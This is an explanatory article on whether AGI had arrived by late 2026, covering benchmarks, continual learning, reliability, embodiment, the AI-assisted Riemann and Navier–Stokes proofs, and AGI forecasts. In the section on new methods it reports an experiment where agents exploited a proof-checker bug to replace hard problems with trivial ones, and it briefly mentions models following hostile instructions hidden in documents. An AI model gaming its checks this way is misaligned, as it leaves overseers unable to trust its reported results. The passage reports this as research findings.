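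Keeping test puzzles secret doesn't stop developers from training to the test. They can have a model invent thousands of puzzles in the same format, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the first two ARC tests, intentionally or not. When Google's Gemini 3 solved a puzzle written as a grid of numbers, its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the standard ARC colours, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or link numbers to colours.

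ARC-AGI-3 may have the same problem. Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the format became public. ARC Prize credits its score to better reasoning, but The Decoder reports that it improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. When one game combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Astra came out six months after the format did, so its scores may also reflect such training.

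Sceptics of AI are accused of the opposite, changing the criteria whenever a machine meets them. Chess and conversation both once seemed to require general intelligence. In many cases the change was reasonable. Deep Blue, for example, showed that a program could play chess without being able to do anything else. But ARC Prize (2025) chooses tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so each new version of its benchmark will show a gap between the two at release, however much AI has improved. Chollet answers that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with such tasks any more. That condition is clear, but it is impossible to be sure it has been met, because someone might still think of another task.

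### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test would have to examine a single system. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that an unreleased model produced the solution and Astra helped to check it. So the result is not evidence of what Astra can do alone. Testers would need to fix the model and its harness before choosing the tasks, so that nobody could prepare for them.

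Testers could adapt the employment test to do this by drawing jobs at random from a long list and giving the system the same manuals, colleagues and few weeks of training that a new employee gets. Supervisors would grade its work and that of new employees without knowing which was which. Because the jobs would last for weeks, the system would need to retain what it had learned in order to succeed.

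Such a test would not need to cover every job. If a system succeeded in all of 20 randomly chosen jobs, testers could be 95% confident that it could do at least 86% of those on the list, because a system that could do fewer would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). To raise the figure from 86% to 95%, they would need 59 jobs. Experiments cannot settle whether the list should include physical work such as nursing and plumbing, so testers would have to decide that beforehand.

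## What do the most capable systems still lack?

The AI systems of late 2026 most clearly lack the ability to retain what they learn from experience and to work reliably on long jobs, both of which a new employee would need to do. Critics also argue that the systems learn inefficiently, that intelligence needs a body, and that language models lack originality and understanding. The evidence for these objections is more mixed, and some depend on how one defines AGI.

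### Learning from less

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, often compares a language model's training text with the data that reaches a young child's eyes. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives his figures:

- A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens. At three bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, the total is 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million bytes, or about 115 terabytes.

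In a February 2026 speech, LeCun estimated that all public internet text amounts to about 100 terabytes, roughly as much data as a child sees in four years or people upload to YouTube in 30 minutes. He concluded that training on text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

The result depends heavily on the data rate assumed for the eyes. In 2024 LeCun used 20 megabytes a second, which gave the child about 50 times as much data as the models of the time. The lower rate has better support. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from measurements on guinea pigs that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or 2.5 megabytes for both eyes. At that rate, the child and the model receive similar amounts of data, so the comparison doesn't show that children learn from less. DeepSeek-V4's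 training text, at about 128 terabytes, is slightly larger than LeCun's total for the child.

Much of what a child sees is also repetitive. Phones can compress video to a hundredth of its size, which would leave the child with only about one terabyte. The true reduction is probably smaller, because the retina has already compressed the image, with more than 100 million light-sensitive cells feeding about a million nerve fibres. LeCun usually answers that repetition helps, since a learner can only predict things that follow a pattern. But a child probably learns less from the thousandth hour in the same living room than from the first. Children born blind are a bigger problem for his argument, because they receive none of the 115 terabytes and still develop general intelligence, so a large volume of visual data can't be essential.

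A newborn also has a head start from evolution. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, so it can't store much detailed knowledge. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find brains that learn quickly from the senses. A language model starts from random parameters, and its pretraining has to make up for both evolution and childhood.

Children need far fewer words than models to learn language. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, estimate that a 13-year-old has encountered fewer than 100 million words. Twenty trillion tokens are roughly 15 trillion words, or 150,000 times as many. Children's input is richer because they also see what people are talking about, but models trained on only 100 million words remain far weaker than a teenager.

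On 22 November 2026, after Elon Musk described a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of superintelligence, LeCun made a related argument about driving. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while developers have billions of hours of data and still no "level 5" car, which could drive anywhere a person can. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. NDTV (2026) quotes an anonymous reply that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training.

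Counting a teenager's whole waking life, and not just 20 hours of driving lessons, narrows the gap in LeCun's example but doesn't close it. Seventeen years at 16 waking hours a day come to about 100,000 hours. One billion hours of driving data is 50 million times as much as the lessons, but still 10,000 times as much as the teenager's waking life. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in mapped areas, which weakens LeCun's example but not his point about the amount of data.

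A fairer comparison would treat pretraining as the equivalent of the teenager's earlier life and count only the practice that the system and the teenager each need to learn a new task. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that current systems do much better on that measure, although the model may have trained on similar games. More of the same methods may therefore be enough for short tasks on a screen. There is no comparable result for physical skills.

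Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness sets a higher standard. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to consume the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. It would be more compact than a person and reason better despite having read far less. No human meets that standard either. Such efficiency matters under Chollet's definition of intelligence, but not for Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI.

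### Learning that lasts

*Continual learning* means learning from experience after training has ended, and retaining what was learned without losing earlier skills. Most language models don't do this because developers fix their parameters before release.

Further training can damage a model because many skills depend on the same parameters. Suppose a tiny model has two parameters, w₁ and w₂. It multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results.

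1. The first task is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1. The model has learned w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, which gives 1 + 1 = 2.
2. The second task is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Only w₁ affects this answer, so training raises w₁ to 3.
3. On the first task, the model now answers 3 + 1 = 4.

Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting* and have known about it since 1989. The values w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would solve both tasks, but training on the second task alone doesn't lead to them. Training on a mixture of both tasks would lead to them, a remedy developers call *replay*. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes other remedies, such as penalising changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks or giving each task its own parameters.

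Replay works well when developers still have the old data. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which models with up to 10 billion parameters learned from new text with almost no loss, because developers mixed in a little old text and adjusted the learning rate. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), which tested models on questions from daily news, also reports more optimistic results than earlier research on forgetting. But in both cases developers updated the model with a large, prepared collection of text. An assistant that learned from each user's corrections would have much less data, and some corrections would be wrong.

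Current agents usually avoid the problem by storing experience in files or in the *context*, the text the model can process at once. At 50 tokens a second, a 256,000-token context fills up in about 85 minutes. The harness then has to drop or summarise some of the text, and a later job may need a detail that was lost.

Even so, stored experience can help a lot. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a nine-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four settings: fixing bugs in one code library, managing files, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and repairing queries to one database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

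| What the agent carried forward | Average success |
|---|---|
| nothing | 28.8% |
| earlier attempts, kept in the context | 49.4% |
| earlier attempts, plus parameter updates by reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

Keeping earlier attempts accounted for most of the gain. Agents with access to these attempts looked up less information, but they often skipped checks that the new task needed. Reinforcement learning helped restore those checks. This is one of the best-controlled results of 2026, but each setting had only 21 to 44 closely related tasks. The main score also didn't measure whether updating the parameters harmed the model's other skills.

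*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, mainly on one model with eight billion parameters, and shows why no single fix has worked so far. In one test, the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia between monthly snapshots while keeping those that hadn't. Rewriting the model's instructions taught it the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Training the model to stay close to its previous version reduced that score more, from about 0.30 to 0.15. A model can therefore forget even when its parameters stay fixed, if new instructions displace old ones.

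A more radical proposal is to let the model edit its own parameters. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model diagnosed its own failures and changed the parameters responsible, without ordinary training. The paper also reports that the model then did significantly better on 490 problems it had not seen. Each editing session started from the original parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether such edits can build up over months without damaging one another.

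The most direct evidence on leading commercial systems comes from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), in which more than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks covering 89 job roles. Each task has five levels, which are different assignments in the same role, and later levels draw on what the agent should have learned earlier. An agent must pass each level to reach the next. Its parameters stay fixed, but its harness stores notes and reusable skills. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure.

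An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would complete 46% of levels and 24% of tasks, almost the same totals. The results therefore show no obvious sign that success became more likely with experience, though harder assignments at later levels could hide an improvement.

### Getting every step right

Partial credit can overstate a system's ability. On the same exam, Opus 5 passed nearly half the levels but completed all five assignments less than a quarter of the time.

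An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step job only about 37% of the time, but this assumes that every mistake is fatal. Suppose instead that it notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes. If p is the chance of getting a step right and n is the number of steps, its chance of completing the job is:

P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))^n

| Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
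|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing nine out of ten mistakes helps an agent as much as making a tenth as many. Repair is harder outside programming. Often no test reveals the mistake, as when the agent misreads a contract, or the agent can't undo it, as when it sends an e-mail to the wrong person.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measured this decay in Gmail tasks where each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A small model trained on a stronger agent's successful attempts completed 40.0% of three-step chains, 20.0% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. A constant 75% chance of success per step would give 42%, 24% and 6%. This is only an approximation, since the same model completed 60.0% of single-step tasks rather than 75%.

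Frontier models are much more reliable than this one and have improved quickly. But even METR's 80% time horizon allows one failure in five, and many jobs need a much higher success rate. More reinforcement learning could reduce the error rate where developers can score the results. For other work, they would first need a dependable way to detect mistakes.

### Intelligence without a body

Many definitions of AGI leave out physical work, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that cognitive and physical intelligence separate so neatly. In a 2021 essay, she described four fallacies in AI research, including the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She argued that much of human thought seems to depend on the body, emotions and social life. Even abstract language draws on physical experience, as when people say they grasp an idea or feel weighed down by debt.

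Jiang and colleagues trace a similar argument to the psychologist Linda Smith. Her 2005 "embodiment hypothesis" is that thinking develops through a person's interaction with the world. Infants learn how objects behave by handling them, and learn about space by coordinating sight with movement. But Jiang and colleagues cite no experiment that tests whether AGI could do without such interaction.

Human development does not settle the question either. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy may never crawl or walk, yet they typically have normal intelligence, so a human mind can develop without extensive movement. But these children still see, hear and feel, and their brains evolved to control bodies.

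Language models are a partial test of Mitchell's view, since many learned from text and pictures without acting in the physical world. They have become very good at mathematics and programming, which suggests that much cognitive work doesn't require a body. But the models may be drawing on physical experience that people have put into words. If so, they should be weakest on things people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. Robot trials are consistent with this, but they mostly measure movement rather than reasoning. A model that improved at written reasoning problems after learning to act in the physical world would be stronger evidence for Mitchell's view.

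LeCun claims that an agent must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and that language models can't. Agents built on language models now complete hours of software work, which is evidence against the second claim, at least for tasks done on a computer. His argument is stronger for the physical world, where sensor data is continuous and noisy.

### New ideas and understanding

Goertzel found that GPT-6 Astra worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself. He told Musser that it lacked a creative spark. This is one expert's experience of one model, and most people would also fail to surprise Goertzel in his own field.

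AI systems have produced results that no one had found before. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose programs and software to score them. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known until then, which dated from 1969. Genewein and colleagues list other examples, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and a proof about the equations of fluid flow. These results make it hard to argue that AI systems completely lack originality.

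Genewein and colleagues describe a possible limit that such results don't rule out, which one of them, Alexander Lerchner, calls the *abstraction barrier*. Language models learn concepts such as force and causality from text by people who had already worked them out. Solving a problem stated in those concepts is different from inventing the concepts. Genewein and colleagues consider it highly improbable that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could derive general relativity, since it would lack even calculus and universal gravitation. To overcome the barrier, a system might have to form concepts from raw sensor data and test them by experiment. Progress would then depend on how fast chemicals react or organisms grow, even if computers were faster.

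There is some evidence against this hypothesis. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero's chess network that didn't seem to appear in human play and showed examples to four grandmasters. All four then found more of AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. So a neural network can form useful concepts that nobody taught it, although AlphaZero had exact rules and millions of practice games, which aren't available in science.

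The linguist Emily Bender argues that language models don't understand language. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller illustrated this with a story about two people on separate islands who send messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages and begins to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander reports an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't give useful advice because it has never seen a stick or a bear. Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and argue that a system can't learn this link from the words alone.

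Their argument doesn't directly cover models that also train on images or learn from the results of their actions, as many now do. Experiments also suggest that predicting symbols can produce a model of what the symbols describe. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could tell from the network's internal numbers which squares were occupied. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, its predicted moves changed to match.

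Bender could reply that a model that tracks a board still doesn't know what a speaker means. No performance test can refute that, because it is a claim about what understanding is. But the octopus story also implies a practical prediction, that such a system will fail when it needs to know about the world. Today's models can suggest sensible ways to deal with a bear, which weakens the argument as a forecast of what language models can do but doesn't refute her definition of meaning.

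### Are new methods needed?

Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's standard recipe isn't enough for human-level AGI. The recipe is pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, after which the model is used with fixed parameters, longer reasoning and tools. They list continual learning, much longer memory and sound decision-making in changing environments among the missing ingredients.

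Researchers disagree about how large the changes must be. Genewein and colleagues distinguish *evolutions* of the present methods, such as a better memory system added to a transformer, from *paradigm shifts*, such as a new kind of network or training. They think AGI will require some evolutions, and that these may be enough. The most serious candidates for a deeper problem are flaws that may come from training on fixed collections of data. One is inventing facts, since the training text doesn't mark which statements are uncertain. Another is obeying hostile instructions hidden in a web page or document. Both have become less common in newer models, but nobody knows whether they will become rare enough to ignore.

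LeCun expects a paradigm shift. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that he calls the industry's focus on language models a "monoculture". His company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build world models instead, so he has a financial interest in being right. He acknowledged that better language models could be a slow path, and said his own approach would not produce human-level AI within a year.

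Improving training also requires better ways to score what systems do. Genewein and colleagues warn of an *evaluation problem*, in which systems improve at whatever developers can measure and exploit any errors in the measurement. In one experiment they describe, a group of agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating but had no power to stop it. Larger models alone wouldn't fix a faulty checker, and more capable ones might find its bugs sooner.

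## Has AGI already arrived?

AGI has already arrived by the loosest definitions researchers defend, which require only that a system can attempt almost any cognitive task or do well in many fields. By early December 2026, it had not arrived by stricter definitions, which require a system to match a typical adult on every cognitive task or do most paid work. In November, an AI model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the best-known open problem in mathematics. But mathematics differs from most work because software can check a proof.

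### The argument from language

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because predicting text requires a wide range of skills. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. His definition requires only that users can ask for an open-ended range of things, with no minimum level of performance, so GPT-3 may have qualified in 2020 despite its weaknesses.

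In people, general intelligence can survive the loss of language. Some patients with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly, and that they can use other programs where they are weak. The many skills that GPT-3 learned from text support his reply, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks AGI has to be good at what it attempts.

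### Breadth plus depth

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February, seven months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Duraisamy's *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* (2026), they define general intelligence as strong abilities in many fields, without requiring a system to be perfect or able to do everything. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

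People's abilities are uneven too, but that is a better reason to excuse gaps in a machine's knowledge than to excuse a missing faculty. A surgeon who can't speak Chinese could learn it in a few years, whereas most current models can't learn anything lasting at all.

The consultancy Forrester also says AGI has arrived, using a definition it wrote in August 2025. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes AGI as software that pursues goals across different fields by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building its own tools. Setting the criteria in advance stops Forrester from adjusting them to suit the result, but it doesn't give others a reason to accept them.

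### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He singled out Astra's ability to operate a user's computer, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Both have a financial interest, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia is one of its main partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

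Nobody can check their claim without a definition of AGI, but testers can measure how well Astra performs specific tasks. Its most impressive score is on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. Tier 4, the hardest part, has research-level problems with definite answers that software can verify. The best model solved about 5% of them when the tier launched in July 2025. OpenAI reports 97.6% for Astra, or about one failure on the corrected set of 43 problems. The tier can therefore no longer show which of the best models is better.

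Astra scores lower on more ordinary computer work. AGI Society lists 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (which tests desktop computer use), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, but these scores leave far more room for improvement than Astra's FrontierMath score does, and they cover the kind of work Brockman emphasised.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

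The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Multiplying 1/(1 − 1/p^s) over every prime number p gives the same value, so the function carries information about the primes. Bernhard Riemann extended it to *complex numbers*, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 he proposed that, apart from simple zeros at the negative even numbers, the function equals zero only where the real part is 1/2. This would limit how far the primes can stray from their average pattern. For example, about 37.6 billion primes lie below one trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for counting them is off by at most about 1.1 million.

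Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026 in a four-page note on his website. He had worked with an unreleased version of Claude, and his timeline of the main steps runs from 6 October to 16 November. A month before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Anthropic had gone public the day before the announcement, and Alpöge writes in the note that the cynical interpretation of that timing is false.

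He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting, a limit on how many points a curve could have. Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every such point. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting a tenfold zero as ten, so if it has a tenfold zero at each point, there can be at most ten points.

Stepanov's method uses calculus to tell whether a zero is repeated, and that doesn't work for whole numbers. The new proof instead uses a long chain of *theta lifts*, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Reports differ on who gets credit for this step. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that Alpöge credits the idea of the chain to Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that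 Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be.

In both accounts, Alpöge contributed the expertise and Claude supplied at least one decisive step. Alpöge also steered the work towards a promising approach. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and he warned that his description of them "might make zero sense".

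### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, instead of a conventional paper. Volunteers found that the code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results used along the way). A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. It doesn't rely on guesses as a language model does, so its check is equally reliable whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

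On 21 November the people who develop Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, said they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same exported proof.
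3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Without this check, a file could give the name "Riemann hypothesis" to a trivial fact such as 1 + 1 = 2, and Lean would accept it.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

They certified the original hypothesis. Alpöge's code also contains a generalised version, which covers primes in regular sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. Maier notes that this is narrower than what mathematicians often mean by the generalised hypothesis. On 22 November a few of the longest checks were still running, but none had rejected the proof. An error now seems very unlikely, because it would have to escape several programs written separately by different people.

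The checks don't show why the hypothesis is true, and nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole proof. He said a written version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, although International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologised for a joke about that figure. Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* reports the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that reading a proof normally gives a reader a deep understanding of why something is true. He expects the computer check to satisfy him, but he still has to do the work of understanding himself.

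The practical loss is limited because a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis confirms the thousands of published results that assume it, even if no one understands the proof. But mathematicians also reuse a proof's methods on other problems, which they can't do until someone explains them. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human being can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. It also says that no mathematician can be fully certain the proof is correct, but the certification the next day largely answered that objection.

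The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not decided by early December whether to pay Alpöge. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era". International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the rules require publication in a recognised outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. An award is therefore unlikely before the end of 2028.

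### The status of the Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI's claim about another of the Clay Institute's problems is less secure. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth flow of fluid in three dimensions can break down. In September OpenAI announced a proof that it can, through a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model produced the proof in 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean.

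OpenAI began this effort after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Critics allege that OpenAI relied on other people's work more than it disclosed, which the company denies. Experts already expected this problem to be the next Clay Institute problem that someone would solve.

Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says only that the problem has "apparently been settled". In December, the proof had still not been verified as confidently as the Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report. OpenAI doesn't intend to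 claim the prize.

### What a proof shows about generality

These proofs are strong evidence of depth, and they follow other successes. In July, for example, Alpöge, working with Claude Fable 5, disproved the decades-old Jacobian conjecture, and several independent mathematicians verified the result (Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). Bridson sees mathematics as an early sign of changes to come elsewhere and says people should no longer underestimate AI's raw intellectual ability (Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*).

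The proofs are weaker evidence of breadth because a system can make an enormous number of mistakes in mathematics and software can easily reject them. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. At roughly 800 tokens a page, the finished manuscript has about 130,000, or one for every million the agents wrote. A checker can help find the useful part of that output, but no similar program can identify which of a million business plans will work or which of a million explanations is right for a worried patient.

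The Riemann proof also had a specialist in charge. Riemann had already stated the problem precisely, whereas a new employee often has to work out what the problem is. Both proofs came from unreleased models, not Astra.

### The case for no

Astra may be general enough to count as AGI, but its supporters have not shown that it is. AGI Society found that researchers had never directly tested Astra on some of the abilities they consider part of general intelligence. For other abilities, such as imitating a person in conversation, the evidence came from earlier GPT models.

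In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Chen and colleagues, Marcus argues that they confuse success on individual, often familiar tasks with intelligence as a whole, and that their claim depends on redefining AGI. The first objection is strong when test questions resemble a model's training data. It is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because training data couldn't have contained a proof that didn't exist, but that is still only one task.

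His second objection is partly right. Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI required far more than breadth and depth, but the term has never had a single agreed meaning.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted to Information Age that Astra would fail at some trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. People can test this prediction, but even if Walsh is right, such failures would rule out AGI only under a definition that requires every human ability. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, arguing that no definition or measurement of AGI is stable enough to judge it by, but this argument counts equally against confidently saying that it isn't.

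### One system, three definitions

Some of these disagreements are about what Astra can do, and others are about what "AGI" means. Applying three definitions to Astra helps to separate the two.

| Definition of AGI | Is Astra AGI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broad competence: strong abilities in many fields | Yes | high scores in mathematics, science, programming and unfamiliar games |
| Matching a typical adult on all cognitive tasks | No | no lasting learning from experience |
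| Outperforming people at most paid work | No, on present evidence | low success on long professional tasks |

Under the first definition, the argument is mostly about words. Chen and Marcus could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether breadth and depth are enough. The question becomes factual only when someone sets a precise standard, such as the median skilled adult in Google DeepMind's grid. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the 2025 update of the DeepMind paper placed AI systems at Emerging, one level below Competent. Nobody has published a comparable rating for Astra.

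The second definition is so strict that one clear failure rules a system out. Astra's parameters don't retain new experience, but whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the harness is part of the system. If stored notes count as memory, testers would have to test whether Astra could use them to learn a job as well as an adult does. Results from other models with note-taking harnesses suggest that it could not.

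Evidence can do the most to settle the question under the third definition, from OpenAI's charter. Astra scored 9.6% on GDPx, though safety filters lowered its score, and its successor did not meet Epoch AI's standard for employees. Both results suggest that the models fall short of the definition. Brockman and Huang would be wrong if they meant this definition, though better results could later prove them right.

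The third definition is still partly a matter of words, because someone has to decide whether physical work counts and what makes work valuable. Information Age quotes Johnson's point that economic value depends on wages, laws and what societies choose to reward. AI can itself change that value. If it makes translation almost free, translation will account for a smaller share of paid work, and a system that translates perfectly will be further from AGI under this definition than it was before.

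## How soon do forecasters expect AGI?

Forecasts made in 2026 put AGI between 2027 and about 2050. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI. Some forecasters mean a system that can do the mental tasks an ordinary adult can, and others mean one that beats most leading professionals. They also disagree about whether AI is about to speed up its own development.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast | Method |
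|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | "minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 | personal judgement |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | model of automated research |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | personal judgement |
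| State of AI Report | October 2026 | AGI, not defined | 2027 | authors' judgement |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | combined forecasts |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | general AI, including a robotics test | October 2032 | combined forecasts |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at most non-physical work | median 2050 | expert panel |
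| AI Impacts | October 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | survey of researchers |

Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive work people can typically do. In September he said it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). His view has been fairly steady, since in a 2011 blog post he already gave 2025 as the most likely year for AGI and 2028 as the average.

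Hassabis has changed his mind much faster. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that he expected AGI in five to ten years in December 2025, by about 2030 in May 2026, and in 2028 or 2029 by October. Kanchwala notes that other outlets give different figures for his earlier forecasts, so exactly how his forecast changed is disputed.

### Surveys and combined forecasts

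In a survey for AI Impacts, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. But the combined answer for when every *occupation* would be fully automatable was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate.

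The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, by the Korean blogger Jason Lee (2026), the panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. That is much harder to achieve than Legg's minimal AGI. The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considered 80% likely, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

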